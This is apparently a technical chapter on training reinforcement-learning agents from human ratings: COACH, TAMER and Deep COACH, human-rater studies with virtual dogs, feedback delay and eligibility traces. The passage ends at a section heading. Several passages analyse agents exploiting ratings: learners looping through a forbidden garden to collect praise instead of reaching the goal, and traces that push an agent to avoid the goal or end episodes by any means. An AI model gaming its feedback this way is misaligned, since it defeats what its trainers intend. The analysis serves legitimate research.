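Researchers have built algorithms on most of these readings. Cobot and the prosthetic arm of Pilarski and colleagues treated ratings as reward. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes Advise, which treats ratings as "right" or "wrong" labels from a person who is sometimes mistaken. The paper lists TAMER among the methods that treat ratings as reward, while the longer 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues lists TAMER among those that treat ratings as the value of an action under the policy the trainer wants. Both descriptions fit, because TAMER picks the action with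 the highest predicted rating and does not look further ahead.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested three of the readings in simulation, with programs instead of human raters. On a grid eight columns wide and five rows high, an agent had to get from one corner to the other end of the same long edge without entering the six cells in between. They used COACH in its simplest form, which is the score rule with no memory, and ran each combination of algorithm and ratings 99 times.

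- Task reward gave +5 at the goal, −1 in a forbidden cell and 0 elsewhere. The rule performed poorly, since the +5 could change only the final step.
- Ratings of +1 for each step that matched the best policy, with the same +5 and −1, taught the task well, though TAMER did slightly better.
- Ratings equal to the advantage under the agent's current policy worked best with COACH. TAMER did very badly at first, and in 29 per cent of runs it never improved in 100 episodes.

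These results agree with the table, but they show only what happens when the ratings have a known meaning. They don't show which meaning people have in mind.

### The case for an advantage

Animal trainers learn to reduce praise for a behaviour once the animal performs it reliably, to give more praise for larger improvements, and to reward an imperfect action until the animal can do better. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that the advantage reproduces all three habits. The second follows from the definition of the advantage as the size of the improvement over current behaviour.

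Praise diminishes because advantage is the difference between an action's value and V(s), the policy's average value in that state. As the probability of an action approaches 1, V(s) approaches that action's value, so its advantage shrinks to zero. Under an optimal policy, every advantage is zero or negative.

Three actions with values 2, 1 and 0 illustrate the third habit. If the agent always takes the worst action, its state value is 0 and the middle action has an advantage of +1. If it always takes the best action, its state value is 2 and the middle action has an advantage of −1. If it takes the best action with probability q and the worst action otherwise, the middle action's advantage is 1 − 2q. The trainer should therefore stop praising the middle action once the agent takes the best action half the time.

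To give such ratings, a person has to know how the agent usually behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues concede that trainers would need access to the learner's internals to give an exact advantage, and that in practice trainers estimate the policy from the actions they see.

### The virtual dogs

Earlier researchers had often seen trainers give less feedback as an agent learned, but tired trainers would also give less, so MacGlashan and colleagues looked for feedback that changed sign. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile quickly without walking on green ones.

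Wang (2020), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition*, describes a layout with two rows of five tiles. The dog started on the second tile of the bottom row, and the goal was the fifth tile of that row, with two green tiles between them. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green tiles, a "good" dog took the shortest way around them, and an "alright" dog first stepped left, away from the goal, and then went around.

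Each participant heard that the dog was already bad, alright or good, and saw an example of that behaviour. They then watched three episodes and rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats. Zero meant "do nothing". The first two episodes showed the dog's usual behaviour. The third always showed the alright route, so all participants saw the same first step in that episode, a move to the left, and only the dog's history differed.

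| Condition | First two episodes | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05, one-sided |
| Steady | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01, two-sided |
| Degrading | Good | −10.8 | −18.0 | 20.7 | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05, one-sided |

The tests in the table are Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which use the ranks of the ratings and do not assume a bell-shaped distribution. A comparison of all three groups also found a difference (p < 0.01). The improving group differed from each of the others (p < 0.01, corrected for multiple comparisons), but the steady and degrading groups did not differ detectably.

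The change of sign is strong evidence that these ratings depended on what the dog had been doing. They fit the advantage less well. A dog that always steps left neither gains nor loses by stepping left again, so the advantage in the steady condition is zero, but participants punished that step. The advantage should be lowest in the degrading condition, yet the mean rating was higher there than in the steady condition. Ratings also varied widely within each group. In the improving group the mean was well below the median, so some participants must have punished the step severely.

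The design limits the conclusion further. The comparison rests on one rated step per person, and MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how many people took part. The dog followed a script and ignored every rating. By the third episode, participants in the steady condition had already rated the same leftward step twice without effect, whereas the step was new in the improving condition. Frustration may therefore explain part of the steady group's harshness. Participants were also told how good their dog was, while someone who trains a real robot has to work it out.

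The study varied the dog's history but compared ratings of only one action, so it doesn't show whether history shifts the ratings of all actions equally. Suppose people who had watched a bad dog would have rated any sensible first step 28 points higher than people who had watched an alright one. That would only raise the baseline, which does not change what the score rule learns on average. The score rule needs ratings to differ between actions in the right way at any given moment, but their general level can move, so they don't have to be true advantages. The chosen-action rule and methods that fit a model to stored ratings do not cancel the level automatically, so the finding is a bigger problem for them.

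### Praise as a comment on the action

A second group of experiments tested whether people use praise as an incentive or as information. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues used a grid of nine tiles. A virtual dog had to walk from the bottom-left tile up and then along the top to a house at the top right, staying out of a garden covering the four bottom-right tiles. In the first experiment, 39 people rated 24 moves, one for every possible step, each by a different dog. The scale ran from −1 (a shock) to +1 (treats), with a scolding at −0.5 and praise at +0.5.

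A dog that walked up, up, right, down, down and left would cut through the garden and return to its starting point. The ratings for this loop added up to +1.20 on average, so a dog seeking as much reward as possible would repeat it for ever and never enter the house. Of the 39 participants, 36 gave at least one loop a positive total. A later experiment replaced the labels with physical rewards and punishments alone for 40 people and verbal ones alone for another 40. At least one loop had a positive total for 36 people in the physical group and 35 in the verbal group.

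The loops are a problem for an algorithm that adds up ratings over time. The score rule with no memory doesn't add them up. In each state it compares the correct step, which people praise, with the wrong steps, which they punish, and it learns the route (second row of the table).

Ho and colleagues also had people train learners that responded to their ratings. In each of three experiments, 180 people taught one of six algorithms for ten simulated days. Two of the algorithms treated a rating as evidence about which action was correct, and people taught them the whole route. The other four maximised total reward and learned to stay on the path, but they generally failed to finish the route because they exploited the praise for steps along the way. People did not reduce that praise when they saw this, and the same pattern appeared when the learner was a virtual child. A developer therefore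 cannot count on raters to notice how an algorithm uses their ratings and adjust to it.

In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates the same thing. This is hard to explain if a punishment is only something unpleasant that the learner tries to avoid.

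Ho and colleagues grouped participants in the first experiment by the similarity of their ratings. Fifteen rated whether an action was correct, and 16 rated it by where the dog ended up. These 16 praised any step onto the path, including a step away from the house. Eleven of them had mentioned going to the house when they described the task beforehand, so most of the group had understood the goal. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier analysis of the same data, measured similarity differently and put 17 people in each group. Only one of the 39 participants gave ratings suited to a learner that maximises reward.

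If a person rated the place the agent reaches, the score rule would teach the agent to stay on the path but leave it wandering up and down. A step forward and a step back along the path earn the same praise, so there is no average push towards either. A step into the garden earns a scolding, so the agent learns to avoid it. General approval can therefore teach the agent something, but only if it depends on the result of the action and not just on the situation before it.

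### Ratings that taper off and standards that move

In a second set of experiments, Ho and colleagues followed the same raters over time. In one, 41 people trained a single scripted dog that improved over four days and then performed perfectly for seven. Praise for correct steps along the way fell by about 0.05 a day on the scale from −1 to 1. After the seven perfect days it was still around 0.43, close to the mark for verbal praise, whereas a true advantage would have been zero. The next day the dog walked the loop through the garden, which now earned an average total of +0.19, no longer distinguishable from zero.

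People's praise therefore fell as an advantage would, but more slowly, and it did not disappear. Under the score rule, the remaining praise has almost no effect once the agent nearly always gets the step right, because updates for frequent actions are small. If the person stops rating, the update is zero and the behaviour does not change.

The participants could also judge how good the dog was. On the days when the dog's scripted probability of acting correctly was changing, their daily estimates of its ability correlated with that probability at 0.93 on average. Their estimates of its improvement since the day before correlated with the true change at only 0.49 on average. A person who compares an action with the agent's usual standard can therefore be fairly well informed, but praise scaled to recent progress is likely to be noisier.

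Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, looked for changing standards in a larger dataset. Fifty people had rated agents continuously, on a scale from −1 to 1, for five or ten minutes in each of three video-game-like tasks. Ji and Chen mapped short clips of the agents' behaviour so that similar clips were close together. In the two longer tasks, neighbouring clips had widely different ratings. Ratings also often differed sharply between nearly identical clips at least 100 time steps apart. They suggest that people reward exploration early in training and penalise it later, when they expect the agent to head for the goal.

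Careless rating would also scatter the colours on such a map, and a clip of three images leaves out much of what the rater had just seen. A separate comparison gives better evidence that raters' standards change. Ji and Chen trained reward models on pairs of clips, each labelled to show which clip had the higher rating. The resulting agents did better when the pairs came from the same five seconds than when they came from the whole session. Random errors alone would affect near and distant pairs equally, whereas a slowly changing standard would mainly affect the distant ones. This test used the 15 raters with the highest scores on cognitive tests. When Ji and Chen built models from each of the 50 raters' own ratings, the resulting agents did slightly worse on one of the tasks than agents trained with an earlier method that predicted the rating itself.

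A rater who judges the agent relative to its current behaviour would also produce the change they describe, in which exploration is praised first and penalised later. A direct update uses each rating once, while the rater's standard still applies, and then discards it. A program that stores ratings and learns from them later has to reconcile conflicting ratings of the same behaviour, such as +0.8 and −0.3.

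A developer can check what raters mean before training starts. The developer can repeat the dog study on their own task by showing different people the same recorded step after a poor run, a similar run or a better run. Asking someone to rate a step towards the goal and a step back from it, both in permitted places, shows whether they are rating the action or the place. Instructions also help. Zhang and colleagues report in their 2021 survey that trainers changed what they meant by silence when experimenters told them whether the agent would take it as positive or negative.

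The same survey reports that some trainers mainly reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, while others mainly punish mistakes. Rating the right action +1 and the wrong one 0 differs from rating them 0 and −1 only in the baseline, so the score rule's average update is the same for both styles.

### What +1 and −1 leave out

Many interfaces offer only two buttons. In the first experiment of Ho and colleagues, raters had a slider, but 79 per cent of their ratings fell within 0.05 of one of its five labelled points. How much is lost by using only two values depends on whether states share weights.

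Suppose first that every state has its own softmax preferences and that the person presses +1 when the advantage of the action taken is positive and −1 when it is negative. Let σ(b) be the sign for action b, and σ̄ the average sign under the policy. Within one state, the expected update to the preference for b is proportional to π(b|s)(σ(b) − σ̄), while the true gradient is proportional to π(b|s) A(s,b). Multiplying the two and adding up over the actions gives

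Σ_b π(b|s)² |A(s,b)| − σ̄ Σ_b π(b|s)² A(s,b)

The second sum is never larger in magnitude than the first. Because advantages average to zero, at least one is positive and one negative unless all are zero, so σ̄ lies strictly between −1 and 1. The whole expression is therefore positive, so the update points uphill, though not in the steepest direction.

For the robot with action values 2, 1 and 0 and probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the true gradient changes the preferences in the proportions 0.36, −0.08 and −0.28. Using only the signs of the advantages changes them in the proportions 0.48, −0.24 and −0.24. The preference for the best action still rises, but the rule penalises the mildly bad action as much as the worst one.

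The argument fails when states share weights. Suppose the robot can drive fast or creep, and its camera features are the same on open floor and at the top of a staircase. It spends 70 per cent of its time on open floor, where the rating for driving fast is 1 higher than the rating for creeping. It spends the other 30 per cent near the stairs, where driving fast is worse by 4. With one set of weights for both places, the score rule follows the weighted average difference:

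0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−4) = −0.5

The rule learns to creep, which is the better choice for a robot that cannot tell the two places apart. Keeping only the sign of each difference gives

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = +0.4

The rule now learns to drive fast everywhere, including at the stairs. Buttons that give the better action +1 and the worse one −1 double this figure but don't change its sign. The common state always determines what the rule learns from signs alone, but with full ratings the rare state determines it once the rating difference there is more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times the difference in the common state. A feature active only near the stairs would remove the conflict by letting the robot learn different behaviour in each place.

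Separate weights do not help if the person rates outcomes that depend on chance. Suppose an action turns out well 30 per cent of the time and is rated +4, and is rated −1 the other 70 per cent. Its average rating is +0.5, but the average of the signs is −0.4. It would therefore rank above an action that always gets 0 if the update used full ratings, but below it if the update used only signs.

A few more rating levels, such as the +4 button in the COACH robot experiments, would preserve some of this information. The trainer in those experiments could also press repeatedly for a larger total. But larger numbers help only if their sizes mean something. The dog study gives some reason to doubt that they do, because the steady and degrading groups were in the opposite order from the one expected of an advantage. If the sizes of a rater's numbers are mostly arbitrary, keeping only the signs removes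 noise as well as information about what is at stake.

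## Matching late and sparse ratings to the actions they judge

Before an update can use a rating, the program has to match it to the action it was for. People need time to see what the agent did, judge it and press a key. MacGlashan and colleagues put this delay at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so a rating arrived about 6 to 24 actions late. A fast robot also gets no rating for most of its actions, because a person can't press a key 30 times a second.

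### What a rating does on the wrong step

Suppose the robot turns left towards the ball and the person presses +1. When the press arrives, the ball is already straight ahead. In this new situation the robot goes forward with probability 0.6 and turns left or right with probability 0.2 each. A program that ignores the delay credits the +1 to whichever action the robot takes now. Under the score rule, the preference for going forward rises by 0.4 if the robot goes forward and falls by 0.6 if it turns. The average change is

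0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0

The same cancellation happens in every state. The person decides on the rating before the robot chooses the action that receives it, so the rating cannot depend on that action and acts as a baseline. A program that credits every rating to a later action therefore learns nothing on average, although each update still changes the policy. If the robot wrongly turns right and then corrects itself, the −1 for the mistake is credited to the correction and makes it less likely. These errors cancel only over many ratings, and a person may give fewer than a hundred.

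The chosen-action rule does worse. In the example, it raises the preference for going forward by 0.6 on average and the preference for each turn by 0.2, so praise for anything most strengthens the action the robot already takes most often. The score rule has a similar fault if the program always takes the most probable action, because the robot then never turns, and no updates from turns offset the increase in the preference for going forward.

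Crediting a rating to an action before the judged one is a different kind of error. The average update need not be zero, because the earlier action may have helped bring about the situation in which the person gave the rating.

### Real-time COACH, line by line

Real-time COACH is the version of COACH that MacGlashan and colleagues wrote for fast decisions. It handles late and sparse ratings with a fixed delay of d steps and an eligibility trace, which is a decaying sum of recent log-probability gradients.

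1. It sets every trace to zero. There is one trace for each decay rate λ.
2. At each step t, it samples an action from the current policy and carries it out.
3. It adds up the button presses received since the last step to get f, and notes which decay rate the trainer has chosen.
4. It updates every trace, whether or not a rating has arrived: e_λ ← λ e_λ + ∇log π(a_{t−d}|s_{t−d}).
5. It changes the policy with the chosen trace: θ ← θ + α f e_λ.

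The fourth line adds the gradient for the action taken d steps ago to the trace. The program has to store the last d states and actions, and it needs an extra line to skip this update during the first d steps, when no such action exists. Each step multiplies the older gradients by λ, so an action taken k steps before the newest one in the trace has weight λ^k. The trace keeps adding gradients when no one gives a rating, so the next rating can change how likely the policy is to choose actions that received no rating of their own.

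The sum in the third line lets a trainer give a stronger rating by pressing repeatedly. But each step lasts only 33 milliseconds, so two presses normally fall in different steps. If the program follows the listing literally, each press causes its own update, and the set of credited actions shifts later with each press. If the presses are five steps apart, the newest action credited by the third press comes ten steps after the newest one credited by the first.

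Several decay rates are useful because a person sometimes wants to rate the last moment and sometimes a long performance. MacGlashan and colleagues set the rate according to the button pressed, using λ = 0.95 for +1 and −1 and λ = 0.9999 for +4. With λ = 0.95, the weight halves about every 13.5 steps, or 0.45 seconds. With λ = 0.9999, it takes nearly four minutes to halve. When a trainer presses +4 after two minutes, the first action of the session still has 70 per cent of the weight of the newest one. If both traces use the same step size, that +4 has about 600 times the total weight of a +1. The listing has no line that clears a trace, so a +4 also credits any blunders from early in the session.

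### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues tested the algorithm on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. It could move forward or backward, rotate either way, or do nothing. The trainer used a Nintendo Wii controller with the three rating buttons and a pause button. The program reduced each camera image to features showing roughly where a pink ball and the orange top of a cylinder were, and how near. The trainer could not see these features.

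The preference for each action was a weighted sum of the features plus tanh(θ_a), a term that did not depend on the image. The tanh function keeps that term between −1 and 1, which limits how much praise for one turn affects preferences in other situations.

The researchers used one set of parameters for all five behaviours, with a delay of six steps, or 0.198 seconds.

- In push–pull, the robot approached the ball when it was far away and backed off when it was near.
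- In hide, it backed away from a near ball and turned away from a far one.
- In ball following, it drove to the ball.
- In alternate, it went back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. The trainer first taught it to approach the ball and turn away once near, then taught the same with the cylinder, and finally put out both objects.
- In cylinder navigation, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then pressed +4. The robot afterwards drove to the cylinder without the ball. Animal trainers call this lure training.

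The robot learned each behaviour in under two minutes, or at most about 3,600 decisions, including the time spent checking that it worked. TAMER, on the same robot, learned only the first three behaviours.

A co-author trained the robot, and MacGlashan and colleagues published a video but no success rates, repeated runs or results from other trainers. The study shows that someone who understands the algorithm can teach a robot this way very quickly. The researchers report no runs with delays other than six steps, so the study does not establish that six was the right choice.

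A delay setting of six steps is close to the shortest reaction time in their own range. *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, a 2017 paper on robot control, reports a reaction delay of about 20 steps, or 660 milliseconds. With a delay setting of six and λ = 0.95, a rating that arrives 20 steps late still gives the judged action a weight of 0.49, but about half of the trace's total weight falls on actions taken after the judged one.

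### Deep COACH and its windows

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, adapted COACH to neural networks that take raw images as input. Their algorithm, Deep COACH, replaces the continuous trace with windows of experience. At every step, the program adds an entry to the current window containing the state and action from d steps ago, the probability the policy gave that action, and any rating that has just arrived. When a rating arrives, the program keeps the last L entries, stores the window and starts a new one, so each stored window has only one rating, in its last entry.

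If d = 1 and L = 10, the values Arumugam and colleagues used, and ratings arrive at steps 4 and 30, the second window contains the actions from steps 20 to 29. The actions from steps 4 to 19 are discarded and never affect the policy. Unlike a COACH trace, a window cannot extend back past the previous rating.

At every step, the program draws 16 stored windows at random. It computes a trace over each one, multiplies the trace by that window's rating and averages the results. With λ = 0.35, the last two actions in a full window get 88 per cent of the weight, so limiting windows to ten actions makes little difference.

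Because the windows are old, the policy that produced the actions is not the one being updated. The program multiplies each gradient by an importance ratio, the action's probability under the current policy divided by its recorded probability. An action that had probability 0.8 then and has 0.4 now gets half weight. If the agent samples its actions with the recorded probabilities, this restores the right average:

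Σ_a p(a|s) (π(a|s)/p(a|s)) ∇log π(a|s) f(s,a) = Σ_a π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) f(s,a)

The ratio does not correct the ratings themselves, so a +1 for a clumsy first improvement stays in the buffer after the person's standard rises. In a run of 500 steps, the program draws up to 8,000 windows from fewer than 100 stored ones, so it applies each rating about 80 times on average.

Three other changes concern the network and the choice of actions.

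- **A frozen image encoder.** Before training, the researchers collected 10,000 images from an agent acting at random. They trained a network to compress each image into 100 numbers and reconstruct the image from them. The compressing half became the first part of the policy and stayed fixed. Ratings changed only two small layers of at most 30 units each, so the 100 numbers play the part of φ(s).
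- **An entropy bonus.** Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over actions. The program adds 1.5 times the entropy's gradient to each update, which keeps the probabilities fairly close together so that a few ratings can change which action is most probable.
- **Greedy actions.** The agent always takes the most probable action, because a trainer finds a jittery mixture of actions hard to rate. The importance ratio assumes sampled actions, so the correction is no longer exact. Arumugam and colleagues say that greedy choice is consistent with COACH, although the published listing of Real-time COACH samples its actions.

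### The Minecraft experiments

Arumugam and colleagues tested Deep COACH in a 10 × 10 room in the video game Minecraft, with a gold block in the centre. The agent saw 84 × 84-pixel colour images and could move forward, rotate left or rotate right. Two of the researchers were the trainers. The team compared Deep COACH with a linear COACH policy built on the same frozen features, and with Deep TAMER, which trains a neural network to predict the ratings.

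In the first task, the agent started at a random place and had to reach the gold block within 200 steps. The agent never received its score, which was +200 for reaching the block and −1 for each step, so a failed episode scored −200. In five trials, Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both learned to reach the block consistently after a few episodes. The linear policy sometimes finished an episode but did not generalise. It could also become so likely to repeat one action that no amount of feedback changed its behaviour.

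In the second task, the agent had to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room for 500 steps. The researchers ran the task three times and recorded the agent's distance from the centre and its angle around the room. With Deep COACH, the angle followed the regular sawtooth pattern that steady circling produces. Deep TAMER circled more slowly and stopped often, and the linear policy showed little regularity. Late in training, Deep COACH sometimes cut across the middle of the room after updates from old windows had disturbed the policy, but it nearly always recovered within a few updates.

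Deep COACH learned each task with fewer than 100 ratings and 10 to 15 minutes of training. Most of the ratings were negative and came early, and the trainers gave fewer as the agent improved.

Deep TAMER struggled on the second task partly because it spread each rating evenly over the actions from 0.2 to 2 seconds earlier. When the trainer rated a left turn and a right turn in quick succession, the two intervals overlapped, so each rating also counted toward the opposite turn. The agent ended up alternating between the two.

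The trainers in these experiments had designed the algorithm, and the researchers chose the settings after what they call prolonged but informal tuning. They did not remove the changes one at a time, so the experiments do not show how much the windows, the frozen encoder or the entropy bonus contributed.

The length of a step is also unclear. The main text gives a one-step delay as just over a second, while a footnote gives the agent's rate as four actions a second. The longer step fits the training times better, since 500 steps at four a second would take only about two minutes. Anyone copying d = 1 would therefore need to work out the delay in seconds first.

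### Comparing ways to spread a rating

All of these methods are versions of one update. If a rating arrives at step t, the program credits the action taken k steps earlier with weight w_k:

Δθ = α f Σ_k w_k ∇log π(a_{t−k}|s_{t−k})

A fixed shift puts all the weight on one step. A trace starts at delay d and multiplies the weight by λ at each earlier step. An even window weights a range of steps equally. A probability distribution weights each step by the probability that the person was reacting to it. TAMER uses a uniform distribution from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before the rating, so at 33 milliseconds a step, each action in that window gets about 5.5 per cent of the rating.

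Spreading a rating over several actions makes it more likely to reach the right one but adds noise from the others. The effect on the number of ratings needed is easy to estimate if the person judges one action and the gradients at different steps are equally large and unrelated. The useful part of the update is then proportional to the judged action's weight, and the noise is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The number of ratings needed for an equally reliable average is therefore proportional to that sum divided by the square of the judged action's weight. The table shows this number relative to the number needed when each rating goes entirely to the judged action, again with steps of 33 milliseconds.

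| Method | Ratings needed if the delay is 0.2 s | Ratings needed if the delay is 0.66 s |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shift of 6 steps | 1 | Never learns |
| Shift of 6 steps, then a trace with λ = 0.95 | 10 | 43 |
| Even window, 0.2 to 0.8 s | 19 | 19 |
| Even window, 0.2 to 4 s | 116 | 116 |

A fixed shift works best when it credits the right action, but it is useless when it credits a later one. At 30 decisions a second, however, people rarely judge a single action. If the person approves of a whole 0.6-second turn, and the features stay the same throughout, the window from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds collects a consistent signal from all 19 steps. Learning then takes one nineteenth as many ratings as with a fixed shift that hits one of them. A fast robot therefore needs to spread each rating over several actions, whereas an agent that takes a second over each action needs only a shift and a very short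 trace.

When the delay varies, the signal-to-noise ratio is highest if each action's weight is proportional to the probability of its delay, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) cites evidence that human response times do not follow a normal distribution. The ex-Gaussian, the distribution of a normal variable plus an exponential one, fits them better than the gamma or log-normal distribution. Its exponential part produces a long tail of slow responses, which a fixed shift would not account for.

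The weights need not match the true delay probabilities exactly. In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) simulated a trainer whose ratings came 0, 1 or 2 steps late with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, while the learner assumed that all three delays were equally likely. By the calculation above, compared with a learner that always credits the right step, a learner needs 2.2 times as many ratings if its weights match those probabilities, 3 times as many if its weights are equal, and 11 times as many if it credits only the current step.

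The experiments, in which an agent had to navigate an 8 × 8 maze, fit this order. Adding the ratings directly to the task's reward improved a standard algorithm called DQN when there was no delay, but the improvement disappeared with delay. The DQN-TAMER agent, which spread each rating evenly over recent steps, outperformed both versions of DQN despite its wrong assumption. It also learned a separate model of the ratings, so spreading may not account for the whole difference. Less frequent ratings slowed every method that used them.

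### Choosing the delay

*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that most systems use a single delay setting, which designers usually find by trial and error. Some systems avoid the problem by pausing the agent at every step until the person has had time to respond. Arumugam and colleagues similarly slowed Minecraft's clock to a fifth of its normal speed.

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) used fixed shifts with 50 trainers who rated continuously by moving a mouse pointer over a scale. In preliminary trials on themselves, the researchers found that a shift of 2 seconds worked best for a bowling game and 1 second for two maze games. Both are longer than the 0.2 to 0.8 seconds that MacGlashan and colleagues give, so a range measured on one task may not suit another. In the maze game where the agent chased a moving opponent, trainers with faster reflexes produced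 better agents. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because those trainers' ratings lined up better with the actions. If so, setting the shift separately for each trainer might help.

Ratings taken from brain signals would arrive sooner. According to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), the electrical response to seeing an error has a negative peak within 80 to 300 milliseconds and a positive one within 200 to 500. This response occurs only after mistakes, so it would replace the −1 button but not the +1.

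Reaction time is only part of the delay, because people may also take a while to notice a mistake or decide that it matters. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, studied people who take over control when a simulated car or robot goes wrong. Sometimes the expert reacted too late, or saw a mistake developing and waited to see whether the agent would recover. They argue that the wait may grow as a policy improves and people come to trust it. Late takeovers taught the policy less than prompt ones, because they showed how to avoid a tree but not how to stay on the road. Widening the window of actions blamed for a takeover to include the original mistake also brought in more harmless actions. Their method learns from takeovers and demonstrations, but someone who gives ratings could wait too.

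Poole and Lee (2026), in *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, tested the length of the window directly. Their method trains a policy offline to imitate recorded demonstrations and uses a person's ratings of the poorer ones to make the actions in them more or less likely. The agent had to reach a goal along a particular route, learning from 10 good demonstrations and 50 poor ones.

| Window | Success rate | Share of steps that broke the route's rules |
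|---|---|---|
| 300 ms | 0.688 ± 0.46 | 0.124 ± 0.25 |
| 600 ms | 0.708 ± 0.45 | 0.097 ± 0.21 |
| 1000 ms | 0.758 ± 0.43 | 0.119 ± 0.30 |

The success rates differ by at most 0.07, about a sixth of the standard deviations shown after the ± signs. Those deviations measure how much single episodes vary, not how uncertain the averages are. A yes-or-no outcome with probability 0.688, for example, always has a standard deviation of 0.46. Poole and Lee averaged over 2,500 episodes per window, from ten evaluations of 50 episodes for each of five training runs. If these episodes were independent, a gap of 0.07 would be far too large to attribute to chance. But they come from only five trained policies, and the table does not show how much those policies differ.

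The best window also depends on the measure, since 1,000 milliseconds gave the most successes and 600 the fewest rule violations. Changing how strongly the ratings influenced learning mattered more, with success rising from 0.506 at a tenth of the standard strength to 0.708 at full standard strength. These figures come from one task and an offline imitation method, so they are weak evidence about COACH.

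### Shifting the ratings as a check

A developer can estimate the delay from a log of one session, provided that the agent sampled its actions. The log must include every rating and its time, along with the state, action and log-probability gradient at every step, computed under the policy at that step. For each shift k, the developer averages f_t ∇log π(a_{t−k}|s_{t−k}), where f_t is the rating given at step t. Negative shifts credit actions that the agent took after the rating, so the true average there is zero and any other value is noise. The shifts where the average is clearly larger than that noise show which actions the person was rating.

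Each average is a long vector, so it helps to reduce it to one number. The developer splits the session's episodes into two halves, computes the average for each half, and takes the dot product of the two averages. The result tends to be positive if a shift gives a real signal, because the two averages then point in a similar direction, and is as likely to be negative as positive if the shift gives only noise.

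The second check is to train again with different shifts, such as 0, 6, 12 and 20 steps when each step lasts 33 milliseconds. A simulated rater with a known delay makes this easy, and repeated runs show how much the results vary by chance. If learning gets much worse when the shift changes by a few steps, the weights cover too few steps for a person whose delay varies. If learning stays the same, the trace may already cover the difference, or the behaviour may change so slowly that neighbouring steps are alike.

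Results that do not change may also mean that the ratings are not driving the policy. The developer can test this by assigning the same ratings to randomly chosen steps. Under the score rule with sampled actions, the policy should then wander without improving. If it still moves steadily in one direction, the update has a bias like that of the chosen-action rule.

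## Adding up ratings over a whole episode

An eligibility trace lets the agent apply a late rating to the action it was meant for. When the trace's decay rate is close to 1, each action also gets credit from every later rating in the episode (one run from the starting state to the end). If the ratings are rewards, this is useful because it counts an action's later consequences. If they are advantages, the extra credit only adds noise. If they are comments such as "correct" and "wrong", it can teach the agent to avoid the goal.

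### What a trace gives each action

Let g_t stand for ∇log π(a_t|s_t) and f_t for the rating of step t, after correcting for reaction time. The trace after step t is

e_t = g_t + λ g_{t−1} + λ² g_{t−2} + …

and the rating changes the parameters by α f_t e_t. If the step size is small enough that the policy barely changes during the episode, the total change is

α Σ_t f_t Σ_{k≤t} λ^{t−k} g_k = α Σ_k g_k Σ_{t≥k} λ^{t−k} f_t

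The left side takes the ratings one at a time and spreads each over the actions that came before it. The right side groups the same products by action. Each action's gradient therefore has the multiplier

f_k + λ f_{k+1} + λ² f_{k+2} + …

which is the action's own rating plus a decayed sum of the later ones. The program gets this result without storing the episode.

If three steps earn ratings of 1, 0 and 1 and the trace decay λ is 0.9, the multipliers are 1.81, 0.9 and 1. The first is the return for the three ratings with a discount factor of 0.9. So if the ratings are rewards, the update is REINFORCE with λ in place of the discount factor γ.

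A trace fixes the short-sightedness of the rule with no memory. In the example of the ball behind a table, that rule sent the robot into the dead end because the detour earned −1 at first and driving straight earned +1. With a trace, the multiplier for the first step of the detour is −1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + λ⁴ if the robot steers well afterwards. This is larger than 1 when λ is above about 0.74, and it reaches 2.52 at λ = 0.95.

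A COACH trace leaves out the weight γ^t that the exact gradient of the discounted return puts on the update for step t. We call this weight the outer discount, to distinguish it from the discount inside each return. Without the outer discount, a decision late in the episode counts as much as one at the start.

### When the ratings are advantages

If every rating is a true advantage, the ratings that follow an action average zero, because advantages average zero under the policy in every state. The average multiplier is therefore the action's own advantage for any λ, so a trace cannot improve the average update.

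A trace makes the update noisier. Advantages at different steps are uncorrelated, so their variances add. If they all have the same variance, a long trace multiplies the variance of an action's multiplier by 1 + λ² + λ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − λ²), or about 10 for λ = 0.95. A trace is still useful if the delay varies or if the person is judging a whole movement, but it should be only as long as needed for those purposes.

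A trace also makes the update depend again on where the rater sets zero. Suppose each rating is the advantage plus a level c(s) that depends only on the state. Without a trace, c(s) is a baseline and cancels in expectation. With a trace, the multiplier for action k also contains λc(s_{k+1}) + λ²c(s_{k+2}) + …. These terms generally don't cancel, because action k affects which states come next and how many steps remain.

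If the task never ends and λ is 0.95, adding 1 to every rating gives every action 20 more, and the change cancels. If the episode ends at a goal, the step that reaches the goal gets only 1 more, while a step that delays arrival gets extra credit from all the steps still to come. A person who rates generously overall therefore pushes the agent away from the goal, and one who rates harshly pushes it to end the episode by any means available, such as driving down the stairs. A programmer who tests an update by adding 10 to every rating should therefore use whole episodes, because the score rule passes this test for a single action but can fail it with a trace.

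### E-COACH

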